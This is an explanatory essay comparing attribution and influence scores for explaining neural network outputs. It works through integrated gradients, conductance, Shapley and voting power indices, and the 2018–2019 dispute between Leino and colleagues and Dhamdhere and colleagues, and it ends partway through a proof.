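# Attribution and Influence as Explanations of Neural Networks: Whether They Are Complementary and Which Uses Favour Each

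## What do attribution and influence each measure?

Researchers use attribution and influence scores to explain a neural network's output. An attribution is the amount of the output that is due to one part of the input or one unit inside the network. An influence is the rate at which the output would change if that part or unit changed. The two can differ. In a network that scores loan applications, a large income may account for most of an applicant's score even though another hundred dollars of income would barely change it. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) drew the distinction in roughly these terms in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They suspected that the two have complementary applications, and left the question of which uses favour each to later work.

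A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long chain of simple operations. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the values in a customer's record. The network has layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to that sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, and the explanations discussed here start once the weights are fixed.

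Most networks produce many outputs, so we must choose a single number to explain. Leino and colleagues call this number the quantity of interest. For an image classifier, it could be the score for "cat", if we want to explain why the network classed a picture as a cat. It could also be the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", if we want to explain how the network tells the two apart. We write f(x) for the quantity of interest at an input x with parts x₁, x₂ and so on. We can also cut the network at some layer and treat the quantity of interest as a function of that layer's activations, which are the numbers its units put out. The calculations we can do for pixels then also apply to internal units.

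### Influence: the response to a change

The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. The entry ∂f/∂xᵢ is the change in f per unit change in xᵢ, for a very small change in xᵢ with every other input held fixed. Standard software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, the procedure also used in training, so this takes little time even for an image with many thousands of pixels.

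In its simplest form, influence is the gradient at one input. Leino and colleagues generalise this by averaging the gradient over a distribution of inputs P:

χᵢ(f, P) = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over inputs x drawn from P

If P contains a single photograph, the average is the gradient at that photograph. If P covers all pictures of cats, the score describes how the network responds across the class. P can also be the whole dataset. The measure is derived from a set of axioms, one of which requires the influence of an input in a linear model to equal its coefficient. The same average taken with respect to an internal unit is called internal influence.

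Several popular methods are variants of the gradient. Saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its importance, use the absolute value of the derivative and so discard its sign. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. Sensitivity analysis, as Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) formulate it in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, squares each derivative. The squared scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply f varies near x, and not to f(x). Montavon et al. say that, for a network that detects cars, such scores show "what makes this image more/less a car" but not what makes it a car in the first place.

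In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a ReLU network on 2,000 artificial records in which the outcome was x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄ plus noise. Across 1,000 test records, the gradient for x₁ stayed close to 1, which is correct because raising x₁ by one always raises the outcome by one. But the amount that x₁ added to each prediction varied with the value of x₁. The gradient gives almost the same score to a record with x₁ = 0.1 and a record with x₁ = 3. Those scores are correct for someone deciding whether to raise x₁, but they don't help explain why one record's prediction was higher than the other's.

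### Attribution: a share of the output

Measuring how much a feature contributed to a network's output requires a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that when people hold a cause responsible for something, they compare what happened with a case in which the cause was absent. A network has no obvious setting for "absent", so the analyst chooses a baseline, a reference input x′, to represent it. They suggest a black image for object recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. They recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output.

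Attributions a₁, a₂ and so on satisfy completeness when they add up to the whole difference that the input makes relative to the baseline:

a₁ + a₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′)

Other authors call the same requirement efficiency, local accuracy or summation to delta. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a check that the attribution leaves nothing out, and think it matters most where people use the model's output as a number. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from a person's credit record.

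Attribution and influence are easiest to tell apart by their units, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) explain in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. Influence is measured in units of output per unit of input, and attribution in units of output. Suppose a network predicts rainfall in millimetres from temperature and air pressure. The influence of temperature is in millimetres per degree and the influence of pressure is in millimetres per hectopascal, so adding them makes no sense. The attributions are both in millimetres, so one can add them or draw them as a pie chart. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the influence of temperature by 5/9 but doesn't change its attribution, provided the baseline still represents the same temperature.

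### Two worked examples

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that needs no network. A simple model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The model is linear, so its partial derivatives are 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, whatever the sums invested. An extra dollar therefore returns nearly ten times as much in x₂ as in x₁. Suppose the investor put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, for a final capital of $115,000. Against a baseline of no investment, x₁ contributed $105,000 and x₂ contributed $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second contribution, which is a slip, since the two would then fall short of its own total.) Influence ranks x₂ first and attribution ranks x₁ first, and both rankings are correct. They differ only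 because the investor put much more money into x₁.

Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives "local attribution" and the contributions "global attribution". They say a user can learn from local attribution how to alter the input to get a desired change in the output. One application is the adversarial perturbation, a tiny alteration to an input that disrupts the network's answer. Global attribution measures the effect of a feature's presence, which they say, without arguing for it, is what one usually wants from an explanation.

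The investment model leaves out something that real networks do all the time, which is to level off. Sundararajan and colleagues show the effect with a one-variable network:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a function's only feature is x, and its output rises with slope 1 from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the influence of x is 0, because a small change in x at the input doesn't change the output. The attribution to x is 1, because the output rises by 1 between the baseline and the input, and completeness requires that the whole increase be attributed to the only feature.

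Sundararajan and colleagues treat the zero gradient as a fault. It violates their proposed axiom that a feature must receive a non-zero score if it is the only difference between input and baseline and the outputs differ. This is a fair objection to presenting a gradient as a share of the output, but a weaker one to using it as a measure of influence. Someone thinking of moving x from 2 to 2.1 learns from the zero that the output will not change, while the attribution of 1 could mislead them into expecting an increase.

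### How to build an attribution from gradients

The simplest attribution method multiplies each input by its derivative:

gradient times input: aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is how the $105,000 and the $10,000 were calculated. Montavon and colleagues interpret the product as giving a feature a high score if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. In a linear model with no constant term, the products add up to the output, a property called completeness. Montavon and colleagues show that this also holds for deep ReLU networks without biases (the constants that units usually add to their weighted sums), because the output of such a network doubles whenever all its inputs double. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is therefore too strict in saying that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions. The method fails in the levelling-off example,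 which does contain a constant, because multiplying the input of 2 by the slope of 0 gives 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, repairs this by looking at more than one point. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

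Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the levelling-off example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The function's slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, as completeness requires. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

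Completeness follows from how the output changes along the line. At each point, the output's rate of change with α is the sum, over all features, of xᵢ − x′ᵢ times the partial derivative there (the chain rule). Integrating that rate over the whole line gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each feature's attribution is the integral of its own term, so the attributions add up to the total change.

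The formula also shows how close the two kinds of score are. The integral is an average of the gradient over a set of inputs, and such an average is an influence in Leino and colleagues' sense, with P spread evenly over the line from baseline to input. They remark themselves that this choice of P yields a measure similar to integrated gradients. What is missing is the distance:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (influence of xᵢ, averaged along the line)

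Influence is measured in output per unit of input, so multiplying it by a distance in units of input gives an attribution, which is measured in units of output. The two measures therefore consist of the same parts, and they differ in practice by which inputs are averaged over and whether the result is multiplied by the distance. Both choices change the result in the levelling-off example: the influence is 0 at the input itself and ½ when averaged along the line, and multiplying that average by the distance gives an attribution of 1.

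The baseline enters the formula twice and can strongly affect the result. Sarpong and Commey take the function f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ the full 1, because x₁ no longer differs from its reference value. The gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for both features and involves no baseline. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, x₂ averages 2, so a record with a typical x₂ gets a contribution of about 2 with a baseline of zero, but near zero with the average record as the baseline, even though the network is the same.

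An example can also depend on an unstated baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference between attribution and influence with sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 0, so x₁ has all the influence. Yet sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1, so they attribute the whole output to x₂. The two scores do rank the inputs differently, but gradient times input would not show this, because both inputs are zero and so are both products. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) would not show it either, because the input and the baseline are the same. Their answer requires a baseline at which the cosine is zero, such as x₂ = π/2. They also warn in the paper that methods of this sort ignore zero-valued inputs even where a zero carries information.

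### Other attribution methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's portion among the units below it in proportion to what they fed into it. The portions in each layer are meant to add up to the same total, a principle Montavon and colleagues compare to current dividing at the junctions of a circuit. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it distributes the difference f(x) − f(x′) and compares each unit's activation at the input with its activation at the baseline.

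The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, it adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over all possible orders. For a linear model with the average record as reference, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from its average. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, but they can still disagree because completeness fixes only the total credit, not how it is divided. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients credits it with the entire output of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, since the output rises only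 when the second feature is added, whichever that is. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective.

Ablation also measures a feature's contribution, but directly, by setting the feature to zero, running the network again and recording how far the output falls. Ancona and colleagues show that this score also equals the input multiplied by a gradient, averaged as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. Scores from ablating features one at a time do not in general satisfy completeness. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two scores add up to 2 rather than 1.

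### Names for the two scores

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" in a less common sense. In the more common usage, which Mamalakis and colleagues follow, a local explanation concerns a single prediction and a global one concerns all samples. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts Ancona and colleagues' sense and notes that it differs from another in use. Mamalakis and colleagues call influence "sensitivity", which is also Sundararajan and colleagues' name for the axiom that gradients violate.

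The term "attribution" is used no more consistently. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) applies it to the coefficients of a linear model, which are partial derivatives and hence influences. In the investment example, these would be the 1.05 and the 10. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists the plain gradient among attribution methods and describes an attribution as reflecting a variable's "influence" on the output, but Koenen and Wright consider plain gradients unsuitable for attributing the effects of individual features. When a paper reports an attribution, its formula is therefore a safer guide to what was measured than the term itself.

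"Influence" here means the gradient of the quantity of interest with respect to an input or unit, at one input or averaged over several, in units of output per unit of input. "Attribution" means the share of the quantity of interest credited to an input or unit, in units of output. "Feature attribution" means attribution to the parts of an input, when contrasting them with training examples. In machine learning, "influence" can also mean the effect on a prediction of including, removing or reweighting a training example, which is always called "training-data influence" below.

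## How did the dispute between the two begin?

The dispute began in 2018 over how to measure which units inside a network matter to a prediction. Leino and colleagues used influence. A few months later, in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) used attribution and argued that influence can get even the sign of a unit's importance wrong. Sundararajan and Yan had introduced integrated gradients the year before. Leino and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, where they raised the still-open question of which uses favour each score.

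Leino and colleagues looked inside the network because pixel scores don't carry over from one picture to the next. A wheel can appear anywhere in a photograph, so knowing which pixels matter in one picture of a car is little help with another. A unit that responds to wheels wherever they appear could help explain the whole class. Dhamdhere and colleagues looked inside because they thought the usual measures of a hidden unit's importance, its activation and its activation times its gradient, could both mislead. They wanted to extend attribution from inputs to hidden units instead.

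### Internal influence

To score internal units, Leino and colleagues cut the network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part, h, turns the input x into the layer's activations z. The upper part, g, turns those activations into the quantity of interest, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The internal influence of unit j is then

χⱼ(f, P) = average of ∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x), over inputs x drawn from P

They derive the measure from axioms, starting with three for the inputs of a network:

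- Linear agreement: in a linear model, the influence of an input is its coefficient.
- Distributional marginality: if two functions have the same partial derivative with respect to xᵢ at every input that P can produce, then xᵢ has the same influence on both.
- Distribution linearity: if P is a mixture of several distributions, the influence under P is the same mixture of the influences under each of them.

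The average gradient is the only measure that satisfies all three axioms. To prove this, let P contain a single input a, and take a linear function whose coefficient for xᵢ equals the derivative of f with respect to xᵢ at a. By linear agreement, the influence of xᵢ on this function is that coefficient. By distributional marginality, xᵢ has the same influence on f, because the two derivatives agree at a, the only input in P. Distribution linearity extends the result from single inputs to any P. Two further axioms extend it to internal units. Under the first, a unit's influence doesn't depend on how the analyst groups the other units when cutting the network. Under the second, a unit that perfectly predicts an input from the remaining inputs has the influence that the input would have had.

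Leino and colleagues included distributional marginality because a network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those it normally receives, and they wanted a score that ignores such behaviour. But linear agreement is the axiom that makes the result an influence. In the investment example above, it requires scores of 1.05 and 10 for the two investments. Anyone who thinks the right answers are $105,000 and $10,000 will reject the first step of the derivation.

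### Experiments with internal influence

Leino and colleagues tested the measure on VGG16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. In one experiment they asked why the network classified certain cars as "sports car" rather than "convertible". They used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible" as the quantity of interest, found the most influential group of units in a middle layer, and highlighted the pixels that group responded to. In most of the pictures these pixels showed the car's roof, which one would expect to separate the two classes. When they explained the "sports car" score alone for one of the pictures, the top two groups responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible also has.

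This illustrates well why the choice of quantity of interest matters. It does little to distinguish influence from attribution, since one can just as easily compute an attribution for a difference of two scores.

In another experiment, Leino and colleagues tested whether a few influential units hold most of what the network has learned about a class. For each unit in a layer of 4,096, they computed its influence on the class score, averaged over pictures of that class. They kept some of the units with the largest positive influence and some with the largest negative influence, set the others to zero, and used the remaining network as a detector for the class. They call such a detector an "expert" if it finds more of the class's pictures than the full network does without losing precision.

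For "chainsaw", the full network had a recall of .14, meaning that it found 14% of the chainsaw pictures. The expert, whose units were chosen by influence, had a recall of .71. Choosing units by average activation level instead gave a recall of .21 at best. The order was the same for the other four classes tested. For "pelican", the recalls were .65 for the full network, .95 for influence and .79 for activation level. Precision was perfect throughout. The best experts used less than a quarter of the layer, and as little as 1% of it was enough to match the full network, whereas the detectors built from activation levels needed at least half. These recalls are the best from a search over the number of units to keep, so they may be somewhat too high for both methods, but the gap between the methods is large.

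The experiment shows that influence identifies the units that matter for a class better than activation level does. Leino and colleagues explain that a unit can be highly active without contributing to the outcome. However, activation level is neither an attribution nor an influence, because it measures only how strongly a unit responds, not what the rest of the network does with the response. To test influence against attribution, the experiment would have needed a third set of experts, chosen by a score such as activation times gradient.

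They compared internal influence with an attribution method, integrated gradients, by switching off internal units in order of influence and pixels in order of integrated gradients, then plotting how fast the class score fell in each case. It fell faster for the internal units. A single ranking of the units averaged over the whole class also did almost as well as a separate ranking for each picture, which was not the case for pixels. This second finding supports their view that internal units generalise across a class. But the two curves differ in both the ranking method and what was switched off. Removing 1% of a network's high-level units may well do more damage than removing 1% of the pixels, whichever method is used to rank them.

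### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues started from integrated gradients, which credits each input with part of the change in output between a baseline x′ and the actual input x. All of that credit has to pass through the hidden layers. They define the conductance of a hidden unit y as the part that passes through y:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Both derivatives are taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the straight line from baseline to input. The sum runs over all inputs. Without it, the formula gives the credit that flows from a single pixel through y, and plotting this credit for each pixel gives a picture of what the unit responds to. By the chain rule, the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′), so conductance satisfies completeness at every layer.

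For comparison, they wrote internal influence with P spread evenly along the same line:

Internal influence(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler way to write conductance, which also makes the comparison easier. They moved the sum inside the integral and noticed that, by the chain rule, Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ is just the rate at which y changes as the input moves along the line. Conductance is therefore

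Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

This is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, except that it follows the path the activations take, which is usually a curve. The two formulas now differ only by the factor dy/dα. Internal influence averages how strongly the output responds to the unit, and conductance weights each response by how fast the unit's activation is changing at that point on the path.

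For an input, this factor is constant and equals the distance from the baseline, so an input's attribution is its average influence multiplied by that distance. A hidden unit's activation can change faster, stop changing or reverse direction along the way. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, point out that its path need not be monotone. So multiplying a unit's internal influence by its total change in activation doesn't in general give its conductance.

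Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019), in the conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, show that treating the hidden layer as the input and following a straight line from its baseline activations to its actual ones can contradict the attributions to the inputs. Suppose a network computes x₁·x₂ through two hidden units, y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, so that the output is √y₁ · y₂. With the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ ½ each. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, it should also receive ½, but a straight line through the hidden layer gives it ⅓. (The paper prints ⅔ because it drops a factor of ½.) Conductance gives y₁ ½ because it follows the curve that the hidden activations trace as the inputs move in a straight line from the baseline.

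The conference version also requires a hidden unit's score to satisfy three axioms. The score must be linear in the function being explained, be zero for any unit that the output doesn't depend on, and satisfy completeness. For functions on a bounded grid of values, only path integrals of the gradient, or weighted combinations of them, satisfy all three. Conductance is one such integral, but Dhamdhere and colleagues admit that their axioms don't single it out. Even for inputs, axioms of this kind are less decisive than they look, since Lundstrom and colleagues later showed that the published uniqueness proof for integrated gradients fails without an additional axiom about when attributions may be negative.

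Each side could therefore cite a theorem. Leino and colleagues assumed in theirs that an input's score in a linear model is its coefficient, while Dhamdhere and colleagues assumed that the scores add up to the change in output. Neither theorem gives a reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

### The counterexamples

Dhamdhere and colleagues use one example to criticize internal influence. A network has one input x and one hidden unit y = −x, and its output is y. The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1.

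1. As x rises from 0 to 1, y falls from 0 to −1, and so does the output.
2. The derivative of the output with respect to y is 1 everywhere, so the internal influence of y is +1 whatever P one chooses.
3. The rate of change of y along the line is −1, so its conductance is 1 × (−1) = −1.

Since y is the only unit in its layer, Dhamdhere and colleagues call it "highly undesirable" for its score to have the opposite sign to the output. This objection is convincing if the score is meant to measure what y contributed. But +1 is correct as a measure of influence, because raising y would raise the output. The output fell here because y fell, and internal influence was never meant to measure the change in y.

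Their example of saturation, or levelling off, is less damaging. It adds a hidden unit, y = 2x, to the levelling-off example from the previous section. The output is min(y, 1), the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. (The paper prints max for min, but max(y, 1) would not level off.) The scores are the same as before. The gradient with respect to y is 0 at the input and averages ½ along the line, and the attribution, here the conductance, is 1. The example is therefore evidence against using the gradient at a single point to measure importance, but not against internal influence averaged along the line, which is the version they tested.

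### Tests on the same units

Dhamdhere and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the VGG16 experiments by applying several scores to the same hidden layers. They used the image classifier Inception and a smaller network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. In both, they scored filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places.

In the ablation test, they removed filters one at a time and measured how far the output fell. For each of 100 images, they correlated a method's scores for its ten highest-ranked filters with these falls. They did a similar test on 100 reviews. In the feature-selection test, they used each method to pick a few filters that seemed important for a class and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone, because filters that matter to a class should help to recognise new members of it. The image version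 of this test used four sets of five ImageNet labels. The conference version of the paper added a task in which the classifier sorts questions by the type of answer they need, such as a date or a number.

| Score | Correlation with ablation: images | Correlation with ablation: reviews | Accuracy, images: 5 filters | Accuracy, images: 20 filters | Accuracy, questions: 5 filters | Accuracy, questions: 20 filters |
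|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation level | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% | 54.2% | 92.1% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% | 73.2% | 91.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% | 80.6% | 91.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% | 86.6% | 93.6% |

Attributions predict the ablation results better than internal influence does, as expected, since ablation measures what a unit contributes. Dhamdhere and colleagues likewise say that removing filters one at a time artificially favours gradient times activation, so they don't treat its higher correlations as evidence that it is better than their own measure, conductance. They don't apply the same caution to conductance's lead over internal influence. The conference version of their paper omits the ablation study.

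One of the ablation findings is harder to dismiss. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the network's answer after 3.7 removals on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only 5 images. Internal influence, at least in this form, therefore seems a poor way to find which filters a particular prediction depends on. Part of the reason may be that the paper seems to rank all 5,484 filters from nine layers together. Influence is measured as output per unit of activation, and a unit of activation may not mean the same thing in different layers.

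The negative correlation on reviews is more puzzling. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain it by the factors that internal influence omits, one of which, the vector of numbers representing each word, is mostly negative in this network. But they also say that activations in such a network are never negative. If so, gradient times activation gets its sign entirely from the gradient, and its correlation was 0.99. The gradient at the input therefore seems to have had the right sign, which suggests that averaging it along the line from the baseline contributed to the negative correlation.

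Feature selection is a fairer test, since it doesn't define importance as the effect of removal. Conductance performed best at all four filter-set sizes, on both the images and the questions, and its lead over the next best score was widest with five filters. Internal influence beat activation level at every size on the images, which agrees with the VGG16 experiments. On the questions it also beat gradient times activation when the classifier had five filters. With 20 filters, all four scores were within about two and a half points of one another. Even this test may favour attribution, because the linear classifier uses the filters' activations. A filter that is rarely active for the class gives the classifier little information, even if the output would respond strongly to that filter.

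These results concern internal influence with P spread along a line from a baseline. For the experts built from VGG16, P was spread over the pictures of a class instead. Neither group compared conductance with internal influence averaged over a class.

### A faster way to compute attributions

Dhamdhere and colleagues had found conductance slow to compute, so they limited their ablation study to 100 images. Shrikumar and colleagues derived a formula for it that needs only ordinary gradient calculations. They used the formula to compare conductance with DeepLIFT, an older attribution method based on differences in activation, on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each image, they reset the 10% of units whose activations differed most from their baselines and checked how well the sum of those units' scores predicted the change in output.

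DeepLIFT did slightly better than conductance in the first layer, with an average error of 422 against 458, and much better in the second, with 146 against 256. It took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance. A cruder score, the gradient multiplied by the unit's difference from its baseline, had nearly the same errors as conductance, although Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting this where networks saturate. They still see a case for conductance because DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

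They repeat the criticism that internal influence ignores the scale of a unit's activations, but they compare one attribution with another and do not test internal influence. Their paper helps someone who already wants an attribution to choose a method, but it does not resolve the disagreement with Leino and colleagues.

Later tools and papers kept both measures. Captum, a software library for explaining networks, includes internal influence and lists it under attribution. In TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, the class that computes internal influence can optionally multiply the result by the activation, which makes the influence closer to an attribution. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) compares its own measure with both and notes that its own measure, although called an influence, reduces to conductance when it involves a single internal unit.

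### The reply: must the scores add up?

Leino and colleagues replied that their critics had assumed completeness was necessary, and that they saw no reason why a measure of sensitivity should satisfy it. They added that integrated gradients can rely on unrealistic inputs, since the points between a baseline and a photograph may not resemble anything the network was trained on.

This argument answers the sign example well, because that example is a problem only for someone who expects a layer's scores to match the change in output. But it doesn't answer the ablation and feature-selection results, which don't assume completeness, and the reply doesn't discuss them.

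They also argue that even a measure of contribution need not satisfy completeness, using an example from voting. A power index measures how much power each member of a voting body has. The values of the Shapley–Shubik index add up to 1, but those of the Banzhaf index, which is also in common use, need not. Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, showed that each index is correct under a different assumption about how people vote. Leino and colleagues cite his later chapter, *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988).

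In a hypothetical committee, A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. A therefore needs the support of B or C, and B and C together cannot pass anything without A.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the members declare their support one after another in a random order, and the member whose votes complete the majority gets the credit. Of the six possible orders, B gets the credit in ABC, C in ACB, and A in the other four. The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

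The Banzhaf index does not depend on order. A member's value is the fraction of possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member is decisive, meaning that the motion passes if that member votes yes and fails otherwise. A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, which is three cases out of four. B is decisive only if A votes yes and C votes no, which is one case out of four, and likewise for C. The values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4.

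Straffin derived both indices from a member's chance of being decisive. If every member votes yes with the same probability p, A is decisive with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and B and C are each decisive with probability p(1 − p).

| Member | Chance of being decisive | Average over all p from 0 to 1 | Value at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − (1 − p)² | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| B | p(1 − p) | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C | p(1 − p) | 1/6 | 1/4 |

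If all members share the same probability p of voting yes and we know nothing about p, averaging over all its possible values gives the Shapley–Shubik index. This would suit a committee whose members judge motions by common standards. If each member independently votes yes with probability ½, we get the Banzhaf index. Straffin had derived the Banzhaf index by assuming that each member's probability is drawn independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* (Leech, 1989) showed that the probabilities can come from any distributions, as long as they are independent and average ½.

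The Banzhaf values add up to more than 1 because two members can be decisive in the same vote. If A and B vote yes and C votes no, the motion passes, but it would fail if either A or B switched to no. Dividing the values by their total gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, but these are no longer the chances of being decisive.

### How far the voting analogy carries

The analogy does show that a sensible measure of importance can fail completeness. The Banzhaf index correctly measures a clearly defined quantity, and its values would no longer do so if they were forced to add up to 1.

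It is less helpful on the choice between attribution and influence. If the members vote yes independently with probabilities a, b and c, the motion passes with probability

f(a, b, c) = a · (b + c − bc)

The partial derivative of f with respect to a is b + c − bc, which is the chance that A is decisive. Likewise, the partial derivatives with respect to b and c are the chances that B and C are decisive. So both indices are averages of a gradient. The Shapley–Shubik index averages it along the diagonal from (0, 0, 0), where everyone is sure to vote no, to (1, 1, 1), where everyone is sure to vote yes. The Banzhaf index uses its value at the midpoint, (½, ½, ½). Both indices are influences as Leino and colleagues define them, with different choices of P.

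The Shapley–Shubik index is also an attribution. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) would follow the same diagonal, and every member travels a distance of exactly 1 along it, so multiplying by the distance changes nothing. But Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize internal influence for leaving out that multiplication, or its counterpart dy/dα for a hidden unit. The voting game has no equivalent of a large income with a small slope, or of a hidden unit whose activation falls while the output's slope with respect to it is positive.

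The two indices also both measure how likely a member is to be decisive, but for different kinds of committee, whereas attribution and influence measure different things about the same network and the same input. Straffin's lesson for choosing P is that the right inputs to average over depend on how the inputs vary together in the situation one wants to explain. His result doesn't tell us when to multiply by the distance travelled.

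Leino and colleagues wrote that they "suspect that both attribution and influence may have complementary applications", and hoped that future work would determine where each is more effective and where the two complement each other. They reported no experiment that tested this suspicion.

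## Can one score do the work of both?

One score cannot do the work of both, because neither determines the other. Functions of a single input are enough to show this. The functions below use a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and each continues in a straight line past x = 1 so that it has a definite slope there.

| Function | Path from x = 0 to x = 1 | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
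| f | rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g | rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 | 1 | −2 |
| h | rises from 0 to 5.5 at x = 0.5, then more slowly to 6 | 6 | 1 |

With one feature, any method that satisfies completeness must give an attribution equal to the output at x = 1 minus the output at x = 0. This difference is 1 for both f and g, but raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g, so the attribution doesn't show which way the output will move. Slope can't replace attribution either, because f and h have the same slope at x = 1 even though x contributed six times as much to h.

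Averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline doesn't help, because that average is the attribution divided by the distance. The slope of g is 4 on the first half of the line and −2 on the second, so its average is 1, the same as for f.

Either score can be estimated from the other when the slope changes little. If the slope of a smooth one-variable function changes by at most K per unit of x, dividing the attribution by the distance d from the baseline gives the slope at the input to within K·d/2. For a linear function, K is zero and the conversion is exact, which fits Ancona and colleagues' finding that attribution methods agree only on linear models.

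### Completeness against weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the conflict affects every saliency map, by which they mean any method that gives one score to each input feature. They work with piecewise-linear functions, which include all ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a single linear formula, w·x + b, within each one. Here w contains one weight per feature and b is a constant. They would like the scores to meet two conditions:

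- Weak dependence: within a region, the scores are the same for every input and depend only on that region's w and b.
- Completeness: a fixed rule recovers the output f(x) from the scores and the input. In the version with a baseline, the rule recovers f(x) − f(x′) from the two points and the scores at each of them.

The gradient satisfies weak dependence because it equals w throughout the region. The usual completeness requirement, that the scores add up to the change in output, clearly conflicts with weak dependence, since scores that stay constant across a region can't add up to an output that varies across it. Their version of completeness is much looser, but they show, mostly by counting, that it conflicts with weak dependence too.

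1. Within a region, the function has D + 1 parameters, namely D weights and one constant.
2. Under weak dependence, these D + 1 numbers determine the D scores. Some two different formulas must therefore produce the same scores.
3. Under completeness, a fixed rule turns the scores and x into the output. As the scores are the same, the rule gives the same output for both formulas at every x in the region.
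4. But two linear formulas that agree throughout a region are the same formula, which contradicts step 2.

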